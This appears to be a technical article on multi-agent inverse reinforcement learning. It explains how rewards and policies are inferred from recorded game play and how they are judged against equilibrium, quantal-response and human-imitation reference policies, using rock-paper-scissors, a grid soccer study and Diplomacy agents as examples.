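# Judging a reward and policy learned from game play against equilibrium policies

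## Games, equilibria and rewards inferred from play

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of someone's behaviour to infer the reward that person is trying to collect. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) treats the case of a single decision-maker whose surroundings do not react. In a game, the surroundings include other players, who do react. Given a record of two players' behaviour, an algorithm typically returns an inferred reward, which assigns a number to each situation in the game, and a learned policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that does well under that reward. Either may be wrong, so researchers test such algorithms on games whose true reward they know but withhold from the algorithm. Even then, they need a way to tell whether the reward and the policy are right.

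### Markov games and their equilibria

The usual model is the Markov game, or stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley defined it in 1953, according to Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015), and Littman proposed it as a setting for several learning agents in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994). The game is always in one of finitely many states. At each step, all players choose actions simultaneously, each receives a reward, and the game moves to a next state. The rewards and the transition probabilities depend on the current state and everyone's actions. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.9, a goal ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a goal now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 10.

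A policy gives each player, for every state, a probability for each available action. It looks only at the current state and ignores how the game got there. Once every player has a policy, player i's expected score from a starting state s is

$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_i(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big],$$

where π stands for all the policies together, and s_t and a_t are the state and the joint action at step t.

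A best response is a policy that maximizes this score when the other players' policies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing policy alone. Shapley proved that two-player zero-sum Markov games always have a Nash equilibrium, and Fink later extended the proof to any number of players and any rewards, according to Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

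A Markov game with a single state and γ = 0 is a table of payoffs. Rock-paper-scissors is an example. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both players get 0 for a tie. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

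In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each throw with probability one third. Against an opponent who does this, every throw wins, ties and loses equally often, so no change of policy can raise a player's expected score. In any equilibrium where players randomise, all the actions a player uses earn the same expected reward, and the unused ones earn no more. Inverse methods rely heavily on this fact because it turns observed play into equations and inequalities about the reward.

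Rock-paper-scissors is a two-player zero-sum game, which means that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Such games have a further quantity, the game value:

$$v^{*}(s)=\max_{\pi^1}\min_{\pi^2}V^{\pi^1,\pi^2}(s)=\min_{\pi^2}\max_{\pi^1}V^{\pi^1,\pi^2}(s).$$

Here V is player 1's expected score. Player 1 can guarantee v* whatever the opponent does, and player 2 can stop player 1 from getting more. In rock-paper-scissors, v* is 0. A zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but they all give the same value, as Wang and Klabjan (2018) point out in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*. Outside zero-sum games, two equilibria of the same game can give the players quite different payoffs, and an evaluator then has to say which one is the standard.

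### From recorded play to a policy

*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) illustrates the whole procedure with an abstract soccer game between two players on a grid of four rows and five columns. The game has 800 states, each defined by the players' positions and which of them has the ball. A player can move, stand still or, with the ball, shoot. The chance of scoring depends on the square from which the player shoots. An observer knows the rules of movement but not where the goals are or how likely a shot from each square is to score.

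Lin and colleagues assume that the observer first watches the players long enough to learn both of their complete policies, and that those policies form an equilibrium. These assumptions are generous, since a real record contains only actions, and a finite number of throws or shots can't determine the exact probabilities behind them.

The next step is to infer the reward from the equilibrium condition that neither player would gain by switching to any other action. When the policies and transitions are known, this condition is a set of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. Many reward functions satisfy these inequalities, so Lin and colleagues pick the one that is most probable under a prior, a guess about the reward made before seeing any play. For a Gaussian prior with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, they minimise ½(r − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ) subject to the inequalities, which is a standard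 quadratic program.

The last step is to solve the game under the inferred reward. This yields an equilibrium policy that a newcomer can use against one of the original players, even if the rules have changed. In the soccer study, the demonstrators (the players whose recorded play is the data) played with an exchange rate of 0.6, which sets how often possession changes when the players meet on a square. The newcomer also played at rates of 0, 0.4 and 1, where copying the old policy would work poorly. The main reason to infer a reward is that it can carry over to new rules.

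Wang and Klabjan dropped the assumption that the demonstrators play an equilibrium, which is implausible for people playing Go. Their algorithm alternates between computing an equilibrium under its current reward and adjusting the reward to narrow the gap between the demonstrators' scores and the equilibrium players' scores.

### Why many rewards fit the same play

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns zero and is a best response, so any recorded play counts as an equilibrium. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, give this as an example of why play alone cannot determine the payoffs, and Wang and Klabjan add a penalty term to their objective to keep the algorithm from reaching this solution. Rescaling is another source of ambiguity. If a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 10 instead of 1, and a loss −10 instead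 of −1, every policy ranks the same against every other, and players who choose the best available action make the same choices.

Games with many steps allow a subtler change, which can alter the reward in every state but leaves the game strategically the same. Take any function F of the state, add F(s) to the reward in each state s, and subtract γ times the expected value of F at the next state. However the players act, the added terms cancel in the expected discounted total, except for F at the starting state, which no player can influence.

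These ambiguities are fairly harmless, apart from the zero reward, but others are not. The payoff table of rock-paper-scissors has nine entries. If the game is zero-sum and both players choose each move one third of the time in equilibrium, it follows only that the three rows have equal averages and so do the three columns. These conditions give four equations, so five numbers remain free. For example, reversing every sign in the table gives a game in which rock beats paper, paper beats scissors and scissors beats rock. Its equilibrium is also one third each, so the two games can't be distinguished by observing any amount of equilibrium play.

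When the game is not zero-sum, rewards that fit the observed play can change which equilibria exist. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) illustrate this in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting stag together but can each settle for hare alone. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. If the record shows only joint stag hunting, a reward fits as long as stag is at least as good as hare for a hunter whose partner hunts stag. The remaining rewards can take any values. One reward table that fits gives each hunter 2 for joint stag hunting, 0 for a mismatch and −1 for joint hare hunting. Stag is then better whatever the partner does, so joint hare hunting is no longer an equilibrium. Another table that fits also gives each hunter 2 for joint stag hunting, but −10 for joint hare hunting, and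 in a mismatch the hare hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter −1. This makes the mismatch an equilibrium, although it was not one in the original game, and an algorithm that solves the game with this second table may well return it.

More data of the same kind does not necessarily help, because the opponent's policy determines which features of a player's reward show up in play. If the opponent mixes two actions evenly, a reward function that gives the player's action 2 against the first and 0 against the second looks the same as one that gives it 0 and 2, because both average 1. If the opponent always played the first action, the averages would be 2 and 0. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves that in some games no algorithm restricted to one fixed pair of policies can guarantee a good result, however long the record. The paper instead lets the learner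 choose its own policies and observe how the other player responds.

Sampling adds another difficulty, which Barbara and colleagues trace to actions that players rarely use. In equilibrium, an action that a player never uses must earn no more than the actions the player does use, but an action used even once in a million games must earn exactly as much as the player's other used actions. A record of ordinary length will not distinguish these cases, though they allow very different rewards.

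Some researchers resolve part of the ambiguity by assuming that players make mistakes in a regular way. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but not always, and the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities is proportional to the difference in their expected rewards. Observed frequencies therefore give information about how much better one action is than another, whereas perfect play would show only that it is no worse. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider zero-sum games whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. If one player has m actions and the other has n, their play gives m + n − 2 linear equations in the weights. These equations determine the weights if and only if the number of independent equations equals the number of weights.

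For rock-paper-scissors, that gives at most four equations, and they cannot determine even the size of the prize, because the players choose each move a third of the time whether a win is worth 1, 100 or nothing. The method also requires knowing how error-prone the players are, because careless players with a large prize can behave just like careful players with a small one. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) infers the reward and the players' precision together, so it has to fix the overall size of the weights by assumption.

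### Judging the policy and the reward separately

A good policy is therefore weak evidence for a good reward. An algorithm that infers the reversed rock-paper-scissors table and solves the game plays each move one third of the time. This is the exact equilibrium policy of the true game, even though the inferred reward treats every win as a loss. The mistake doesn't affect the policy until the rules change. If neither player can use scissors, the equilibrium policy in the true game is to play paper every time, but an algorithm using the reversed reward plays rock and loses every round to paper.

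An inferred reward can also be close to the true one and still lead to a bad policy. Bergerault and colleagues illustrate this with rangers who plan patrols around an estimate of what poachers want. In a toy version with two sites, suppose a poacher values the river at 1.01 and the forest at 1.00, and goes to the better site regardless of patrols. The ranger scores 1 for being at the same site as the poacher and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that infers 1.00 for the river and 1.01 for the forest is off by only 0.01 on each, but a ranger who relies on it goes to the forest every day and never meets the poacher. Small errors do less harm in zero-sum games. If no payoff in a one-step zero-sum game is off by more than 0.01, the equilibrium policy of the inferred game still guarantees at least the true game's value minus 0.02. Over many steps the errors accumulate, and with a discount factor of γ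 = 0.9 that 0.02 grows to 0.2.

An evaluator therefore has to examine the policy and the reward separately. Rock-paper-scissors is a small enough example to work through by hand. Suppose two algorithms learn from records of people playing it. The first returns the policy "always rock", which it could have derived from a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy is equally good under that reward. The second returns 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, perhaps by counting ten throws from a demonstrator who actually plays each move a third of the time. Neither is the equilibrium policy, but the second is close enough that the difference could easily be due to chance in such a short record.

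## Choosing and computing the reference policy

An evaluator who wants an equilibrium policy as the reference usually has to compute it from the true reward. Rock-paper-scissors is one of the few games whose equilibrium is easy to find, because its three throws are symmetric. In other games the computation is rarely exact, and outside zero-sum games there may be several equilibria to choose from.

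### Small games: Shapley's iteration

Shapley's 1953 proof that zero-sum Markov games have a value also contains a method for computing it. Suppose the players knew what every state was worth. Their choice in any one state would then be an ordinary matrix game, in which each payoff is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected worth of the next state. Nobody knows these worths at the start, so the method begins with a guess, solves the matrix game in every state, takes the resulting values as the next guess, and repeats:

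$$v_{n+1}(s)=\operatorname{val}\Big[r(s,a^1,a^2)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a^1,a^2)\,v_n(s')\Big].$$

Here val means the value of the matrix game whose rows and columns are the two players' actions.

Raghavan, in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, works through an example with γ = 0.5. Each player has two actions, A and B. If both choose A, player 1 gets 3, and if both choose B, player 1 gets 1. In either case they play again. If their choices differ, player 1 gets nothing and the game moves to a dead state where nobody ever scores. If the live state is worth v, its matrix game is

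| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 0.5v | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 + 0.5v |

A matrix with positive numbers a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has value ab/(a + b), and both players choose A with probability b/(a + b) in equilibrium. The iteration from v = 0 runs as follows.

| Sweep | Guess for v | New value | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.750 | 25.0% |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.977 | 28.9% |
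| 3 | 0.977 | 1.043 | 29.9% |
| Limit | 1.070 | 1.070 | 30.3% |

The values converge because the guess is multiplied by γ before it enters the matrix, so each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Convergence can still be slow. In the worst case, cutting the error a thousandfold takes 66 sweeps with γ = 0.9 and 688 with γ = 0.99. If the last sweep changed no value by more than δ, the remaining error is at most γδ/(1 − γ), so the evaluator can bound it without knowing the exact values. In the example, the third sweep changed v by 0.066, which gives a bound of 0.066, and the actual error is 0.027.

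Even this small game can't be solved exactly with ordinary arithmetic, because its value, (−4 + 2√13)/3, is irrational although all the payoffs are whole numbers. Raghavan lists special classes of games that a computer can solve exactly in finitely many steps, such as zero-sum games in which one player alone controls the transitions. For other games, the reference policy is an approximation. If the values are off by ε, the policy they produce can fall short of the game value by up to 2γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the values can put the policy up to 0.18 below the game value.

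The reference policy also depends on the discount factor γ. In Raghavan's example, the players choose A 25% of the time when γ = 0, 30% when γ = 0.5 and 35% when γ = 0.9. An evaluator who solves the game with a convenient γ instead of the true one gets the equilibrium of a different game.

Shapley's method discards the policies it finds along the way and keeps only the values. Hoffman and Karp's later method fixes player 2's current policy and computes player 1's best response over the whole game before updating the values. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method calculates exactly what the two current policies would earn against each other, which resembles Newton's method for solving equations. Raghavan reports that in Breton's tests on random games with 15 states and 15 actions per state, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method was the fastest whenever it converged, but it doesn't always converge.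 In the same tests, Shapley's method found better policies than Hoffman and Karp's but worse values.

The result is easy to check in a small game, whatever method produced it. The evaluator computes each player's expected return from every state under the two policies, then looks for a state where either player could gain by choosing a different action once. If no such state exists, the policies are an equilibrium. Lin and colleagues infer rewards from the same condition.

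### Large games: adversarial training

Wang and Klabjan test their algorithm on a chasing game with two predators and two prey on a 5 × 5 grid. The game has 390,625 states, and each side has 25 combinations of moves in every state, so one sweep of Shapley's iteration would require solving 390,625 matrix games, each 25 × 25. They instead represent each side's policy with a neural network and train it against an opponent that is always learning to beat it.

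Their method looks for the policy f that maximises

$$F(f)=\min_{g}\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}V^{f,g}(s),$$

which is the average score of f, over all |S| starting states, against its toughest opponent g. Training alternates between the two networks. In every 100 updates, 90 go to the opponent, to bring it close to a best response, and 10 go to the policy, to move it slightly in the direction that scores better against that opponent. For the first 5,000 of every 50,000 updates, only the opponent learns. Its learning rate is also three times as high. A separate run with the roles reversed produces the other side's policy.

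Rock-paper-scissors shows why the policy has to move slowly. Suppose it plays 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors. The best response is to play paper every time, which gains 0.1 a round. If the policy then switched entirely to scissors, which beats paper, the next opponent would play rock and win every round. If it instead shifts only five percentage points from rock to scissors, it becomes 35% rock, 30% paper and 35% scissors, and the best response, now rock, gains only 0.05. But further steps of the same size bring no improvement. The policy goes to 35–35–30, then 30–35–35, then back to 35–30–35, and the best response gains 0.05 each time. Getting closer to one third each requires smaller steps.

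Wang and Klabjan prove that F has no local maxima, so a policy that no small change can improve is already an equilibrium policy. The proof assumes that training can freely adjust the probability of each action in each state separately. Changing a neural network's policy in one state also changes it in others, so the proof does not cover neural networks. The proof also requires an improvement to hold against every best response at once, but the algorithm trains one opponent at a time.

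The reference policy therefore needs to be tested too. Wang and Klabjan compare three scores: the two trained policies against each other, the predators' policy against preys trained to beat it, and the preys' policy against predators trained to beat it. At an exact equilibrium all three would be equal, and in the chasing game they end up close. This check can miss a weakness if the trained opponents aren't good enough to find it.

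A bad reference can easily go unnoticed. Wang and Klabjan also adapted an older optimisation method to neural networks and played the resulting predators against preys trained with their own method. Scores in this game are negative, and predators want them close to zero. On the 5 × 5 grid, the older method's predators averaged −21.2, almost as good as the −20.3 of Wang and Klabjan's predators. On a 10 × 10 grid, the older method's predators averaged −87.4, Wang and Klabjan's averaged −44.7, and predators moving at random averaged −94.2. A test on the small grid alone would not have shown that the older method's predators were barely better than random on the large one. Its preys on the large grid were nearly as good as Wang and Klabjan's, so each side's policy needs checking separately.

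### Which equilibrium?

In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and player 1's policy from one equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with player 2's policy from another. The choice of equilibrium therefore matters little when both players use equilibrium policies.

Even in a two-player zero-sum game, the choice of equilibrium policy as the reference can matter when the opponent's policy is flawed. Suppose player 1 chooses up or down and player 2 chooses left or right. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if they choose down and right, and otherwise both get 0. Player 2 should always go left, and both up and down are then equilibrium policies for player 1. If a learned policy for player 2 always goes right, a reference that plays down wins 1 every time, while one that plays up always gets 0.

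Outside zero-sum games, policies from different equilibria can score badly against each other. Suppose two people walking towards each other each step to their left or right, and both get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. Both choosing left is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing right. If the learned policy comes from the left equilibrium and the reference policy from the right one, both score 0. A policy that chose at random would average 0.5 against the same reference, so the test would rank it above the learned policy, even though the learned policy is an equilibrium policy.

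The reference policy also becomes harder to compute when the game is not zero-sum. Shapley's iteration replaces each matrix game with its value, but without the zero-sum condition a matrix game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the result depends on which equilibrium the program picks in each state.

The same problem arises in games too large to analyse by hand. In Diplomacy, a board game, seven players compete for 34 supply centres. They move simultaneously and need each other's support to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested DORA, an agent that had learned entirely by playing against itself. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy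 and did very well in the full game with copies of itself. In seven-player games with six humans, it averaged 13% of the points, about an equal share, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that a complex game allows countless conventions for cooperating, that people use only a few of them, and that nothing leads an agent that never sees human play to settle on those.

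In a game with several equilibria, an evaluator has to choose the reference equilibrium before the test. If the demonstrators always step to the left, the reference policy should too. If the recorded play doesn't show which equilibrium the demonstrators followed, the evaluator can play the learned policy against a reference from each known equilibrium and report all the scores.

### References for imperfect players

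Demonstrators who make mistakes don't play any Nash equilibrium. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that Nash equilibrium assumes players never choose an inferior action, so methods that rely on it may cope badly with real demonstrators. Quantal response equilibrium allows for mistakes. In its usual logit form, player i chooses action a in state s with probability

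$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\lambda\,Q_i(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\lambda\,Q_i(s,a')\big)},$$

where Q_i(s,a) is the score that player i can expect after choosing a, given how everyone plays, and λ is the player's rationality. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, a player with λ = 0 chooses between them at random. With λ = 1 the player takes the better one 73% of the time, and with λ = 5, 99.3%.

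In a game, Q depends on the other players' policies, which follow the same formula, so an equilibrium is a set of policies that satisfies all the formulas together. The matrix from the first sweep of Raghavan's example, with 3 and 1 on the diagonal, shows how λ changes the equilibrium. In the Nash equilibrium, both players choose A a quarter of the time. With λ = 5, player 1 chooses it 32% of the time and player 2 21%. With λ = 1, the figures are 51% and 26%, so player 1 plays A twice as often as in the Nash equilibrium, attracted by the reward of 3. A learned policy that plays A half the time may therefore accurately describe how error-prone people play, even though it looks badly wrong compared with a Nash reference.

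A two-player zero-sum game has only one quantal response equilibrium for any given λ, as *Blind Inverse Game Theory* notes, so the evaluator does not have to choose among equilibria. Coordination games can have several. Suppose two people each choose left or right and want to match. With λ = 1, the only quantal response equilibrium has both choosing at random. With λ = 5, there are three, including one in which both choose left 99.3% of the time and one in which both choose right 99.3% of the time.

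Yu and colleagues use a variant in which the players take turns revising their actions, each using the logit formula to respond to the others' latest actions. With λ = 1, these players end up on the same side 73% of the time, compared with 50% for players who choose independently. This reference suits people who can adjust to each other before acting.

The evaluator also has to choose λ. Because they know the true reward, they can estimate λ from the record. For example, if the demonstrators choose between two actions with payoffs of 1 and 0 and take the better one 88% of the time, λ is about 2.

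Researchers often add a bonus for randomness when they train policies, which leads to logit policies of this kind. Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Variational Stochastic Games*, prove a limit on the error from using such a policy as a Nash reference. In a game of T steps with at most |A| actions per player, no player can gain more than T log |A| by deviating alone. For ten steps and five actions, the limit is about 16. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this limit is uninformative because no player can gain more than 10 over the whole game anyway. Making the rewards 100 times larger relative to the bonus lowers the limit to about 0.16 in the original units, which is useful.

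### Human play as the reference

Quantal response equilibrium assumes that people's mistakes depend only on how much they reduce the player's payoff. Real players also have habits, such as favourite openings, that payoffs don't explain. With enough records of human games, an evaluator can use human play as the reference, usually by training a neural network to predict people's moves.

Such an imitation policy tends to be weaker than the people it imitates. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) discuss a chess model trained on the games of players rated 1900 to 1999, which they judge to be hundreds of rating points weaker than those players. It predicts 53.2% of the moves of players at that level. Letting it look ahead before moving, while keeping it close to its original predictions, raised the figure to 54.3% and made the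 policy much stronger. In Go, looking ahead raised prediction accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. Pure imitation captures too little of the planning that human players do. A learned policy that beats an imitation reference may therefore still be weaker than the demonstrators.

For Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues built the compromise between strength and imitation into what each player tries to maximise:

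$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-w\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i).$$

Here u_i is the player's expected score, τ_i is the imitation policy, D_KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far the player's policy departs from τ_i, and w is the weight on this penalty. While the other players' policies stay fixed, the player does best by playing each action a with probability proportional to τ_i(a) exp(Q_i(a)/w). Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and people choose the better one only 10% of the time. The resulting policy chooses it 23% of the time when w = 1 and 94% of the time when w = 0.2. If τ_i gives every action the same probability, the result is the quantal response formula with λ = 1/w.

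With w = 0.1, this policy predicted human moves in Diplomacy about as well as pure imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much as pure imitation against six imitation players. With w = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than the same kind of search without a penalty and also predicted human moves better. A small penalty for departing from human play therefore did not weaken the policy, but the larger penalty needed to match imitation's accuracy led to a smaller gain over imitation. The imitation policy was weak. In games among a pool of eight different agents, it averaged 7.9%, compared with 32.9% for the policy with w = 0.001 and 14.3% for an equal share.

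Bakhtin and colleagues extended the method with an agent called Diplodocus. It assumes that the other players differ in how closely they follow human habits, and it applies a small penalty when its own moves depart from human play. It keeps this penalty throughout self-play training, because agents that started from human play but trained without the penalty drifted away from human play. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, the two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26% and ranked first and third by Elo rating. The human who ranked second averaged 25%. The standard errors are 4 to 6 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, but the agent clearly plays at expert level with human partners, which DORA did not.

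### Strong play or faithful play

Comparing a learned policy with an equilibrium policy tests how well it plays, while comparing it with the demonstrator's policy tests how closely it imitates. Suppose a demonstrator in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 40% of the time. A learned policy with the same move frequencies is a perfect copy but slightly exploitable, whereas one that plays each move a third of the time is unexploitable but a less accurate copy. Both comparisons are valid, but an evaluator has to know whether the policy was meant to play well or to imitate the demonstrator.

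A practice partner for a chess player rated 1500 should make the mistakes of a 1500-rated player, so the reference is human play at that level. An equilibrium reference is right for Wang and Klabjan's purposes, because they want to recover what their demonstrators were trying to do without copying their errors. They deliberately make the demonstrators deviate from equilibrium in 5%, 10% or 20% of moves.

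Sometimes the intended behaviour is to do well among people, which differs from both equilibrium play and imitation. A best response to the imitation policy may be a poor reference for this. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a best-response agent, BRBot, which averaged 18% in games against a varied population of other agents, while the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 29% and 28%. In the human tournament BRBot averaged 23%, a few points behind them, though that gap is within the margin of error. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that BRBot had learned to exploit blunders that the imitation policy makes and people mostly avoid.

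## Playing the learned policy against the reference policy

The evaluator can test the learned policy by playing it against the reference policy for many rounds and scoring the results with the true reward. The learned policy comes from solving the game under the inferred reward, so it may be excellent by that reward and still lose every round.

The head-to-head loss is the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the game value:

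$$L(s)=v^{*}(s)-V^{\hat\pi^{1},\,\pi^{*2}}(s).$$

Here π̂¹ is the learned policy in player 1's seat, π*² is the reference policy in player 2's seat, and V is player 1's expected score under the true reward. The loss is never negative, because an equilibrium policy for player 2 stops player 1 from scoring more than v*. A negative measured loss is due to chance or to a reference policy that is not quite an equilibrium policy. Outside zero-sum games, player 1's score in the reference equilibrium replaces v*. The loss still can't be negative, because no player can gain by being the only one to deviate from a Nash equilibrium.

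Suppose rock-paper-scissors gains a fourth throw, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. In equilibrium, players never throw rock and choose each of the other three a third of the time. Against an equilibrium player, paper, scissors and the well break even, while rock loses a third of a point per round on average. A learned policy of "always rock" has a head-to-head loss of 0.33, and one that plays 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors loses 0.13. In the ordinary game both would have a loss of zero, because every throw breaks even against an equilibrium player.

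In a small game, the evaluator can calculate the loss without playing any rounds. With both policies fixed, the expected scores satisfy one linear equation per state:

$$V(s)=\bar r(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}g(s'\mid s)\,V(s'),$$

where r̄ is the true reward and g the transition probability, both averaged over the two players' actions. Larger games require simulation, which also produces win rates that are easy to read.

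Recent work often replaces the fixed reference with an opponent who reacts. Bergerault and colleagues also derive a policy from the inferred reward and score it under the true one, but their opponent knows the policy and responds to it. Their loss is the best score any policy could get against this opponent minus the learned policy's score. They prove that in the hardest games, halving this loss takes about four times as many observations, even if the learner chooses which policies to try. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, measure how far two policies are from equilibrium by how much best responses would score against them.

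### The soccer experiment of 2014

Lin and colleagues used such a contest in their soccer study. On the grid of 20 squares, the target is the two middle squares at the left edge for player A and at the right edge for player B. A player scores by carrying the ball into a target square or by shooting. A shot succeeds with probability 1 from the target squares, then 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 from squares further away, and 0 from the far corners. After a goal or a missed shot, the players return to their starting squares and one of them, chosen at random, gets the ball. The discount factor is 0.9.

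The demonstrators had played at an exchange rate of 0.6, so the ball changed hands 60% of the time when they landed on the same square. Lin and colleagues tested the newcomer in A's place at rates of 0.4, 1 and 0. The newcomer used an equilibrium policy based on the inferred reward, while B used one based on the true reward. The researchers simulated 10,000 rounds at each rate and counted only those that one side won.

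The inferred reward depends on the prior, and Lin and colleagues tried six, combining three means with two covariance matrices. The mean is a guess at the rewards themselves:

- The weak mean gives a player 0.8 in every state where that player has the ball, and −0.8 where the opponent has it.
- The medium mean gives 1 for having the ball in any of the four squares along the edge where the target lies, and 0.5 for a shot from anywhere.
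- The strong mean is the same, except that only the two real target squares earn the 1.

The covariance matrix describes which rewards are correlated. The weak matrix treats all rewards as unrelated. The strong matrix encodes the facts that a shot's value depends only on where the shooter stands and that all actions other than shooting earn the same reward in a given state.

The table gives the newcomer's share of the decisive rounds and the root-mean-square difference between the inferred and true shot probabilities over the 20 squares for each player.

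| Basis of the newcomer's policy | Distance from true shot probabilities | Wins at rate 0.4 | Wins at rate 1 | Wins at rate 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 49.95% | 50.08% | 49.43% |
| Random play | – | 22.78% | 19.22% | 22.91% |
| Weak mean, weak covariance | 0.4535 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Weak mean, strong covariance | 0.0671 | 49.58% | 49.78% | 50.66% |
| Medium mean, weak covariance | 0.2169 | 37.62% | 38.95% | 36.29% |
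| Medium mean, strong covariance | 0.0387 | 49.70% | 49.63% | 49.84% |
| Strong mean, weak covariance | 0.2058 | 37.63% | 37.32% | 49.31% |
| Strong mean, strong covariance | 0.0259 | 49.16% | 49.75% | 49.84% |

The two sides are evenly matched when both know the true reward, so the learned policy can be expected to win at most 50% of the time. The policies learned from all three rewards inferred with the strong covariance reach 50%, within sampling error. If a goal counts as 1 and a conceded goal as −1, a win rate of 37.62% means an average loss of 0.25 per decisive round, compared with 0.54 for random play and 1 for the weakest prior.

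The covariance matters so much because the record of play corrects the prior only where the two conflict. The weak mean assumes that every shot has an 80% chance of success, which is 0.49 from the truth by the measure in the table. With the weak covariance, inference reduces this distance only to 0.4535. The chance of scoring from one square affects the reward in 20 states, one for each position of the opponent, and the weak matrix treats these 20 rewards as unrelated, so evidence about one does little to improve the estimates of the others. The strong matrix correlates them, and the distance from the same starting mean falls to 0.0671.

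With the medium mean and strong covariance, the inferred reward also identified the correct two goal squares, although all four squares along the edge were possible targets under the prior.

Larger errors in the inferred reward generally meant fewer wins, but the losses weren't proportional to the error. At a rate of 0.4, increasing the distance from 0.0259 to 0.0671 did not measurably lower the win rate, a distance of about 0.21 lowered it by 12 percentage points, and a distance of 0.4535 reduced it to zero. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern of decline and then sudden collapse when they measured the distance over the entire reward function instead of only the shots. They concluded that the structure of the unknown rewards matters much more than their exact values. The evidence for the collapse comes from a single inferred reward, so the experiment can't show how large an error is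 needed to cause it.

How much an error affects the win rate also depends on the rules of the game. The medium and strong means with weak covariance have almost equal distances and almost equal win rates at exchange rates of 0.4 and 1. At a rate of 0, the strong mean's win rate rises to 49.31%, while the medium mean's stays at 36.29%. This is probably because nobody can take the ball away at this rate, so a player who knows where the goal is can walk there without having to judge a shot. The strong mean includes the exact target squares, while the medium mean includes two wrong ones.

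Lin and colleagues also repeated the inference, using the strongest prior, on games recorded at exchange rates from 0 to 1. The inferred shot probabilities were less accurate at lower rates. At a rate of 0.2, a player who meets the opponent four times on the way to the goal still keeps the ball with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. That player never shoots from squares where the chance of scoring is 30% or 10%, so the record contains little evidence about those shots.

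### How a reward can do worse than random play

A policy that moves at random won about a fifth of the decisive rounds, while the policy from the weakest prior won none. The prior's reward for possession probably explains this. A player who could keep the ball forever would collect 0.8 at every step, for a discounted total of 8. A player who shoots collects 0.8 once. The game then restarts with an even chance of getting the ball, which is worth 0 on average. The best policy under such a reward is to run away with the ball and never shoot, whereas a random player sometimes shoots and scores.

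The algorithm moves the inferred reward away from the prior only as far as needed to make the demonstrators' play an equilibrium. It therefore tends to stop at a reward under which shooting is only just as good as keeping the ball. A change in the exchange rate can then make keeping it the better choice.

Rewarding possession does no harm if the reward for giving up the ball makes up for the possession rewards lost afterward. This holds for the harmless change of reward described earlier, which adds F(s) and subtracts γ times the expected next F. Let F be 8 when a player has the ball and −8 when the opponent has it. Keeping the ball then adds 8 − 0.9 × 8 = 0.8 per step, the same as under the weak mean. A shot that leads to an even restart adds 8 − 0.9 × 0 = 8, which equals the discounted total from keeping the ball forever. The weak mean adds only 0.8 for the shot, so it changes which policy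 is best.

Designers who write rewards by hand run into the same problem when they add bonuses to help a system learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this practice to bonuses that lacked the compensating form.

### Dropping the zero-sum assumption

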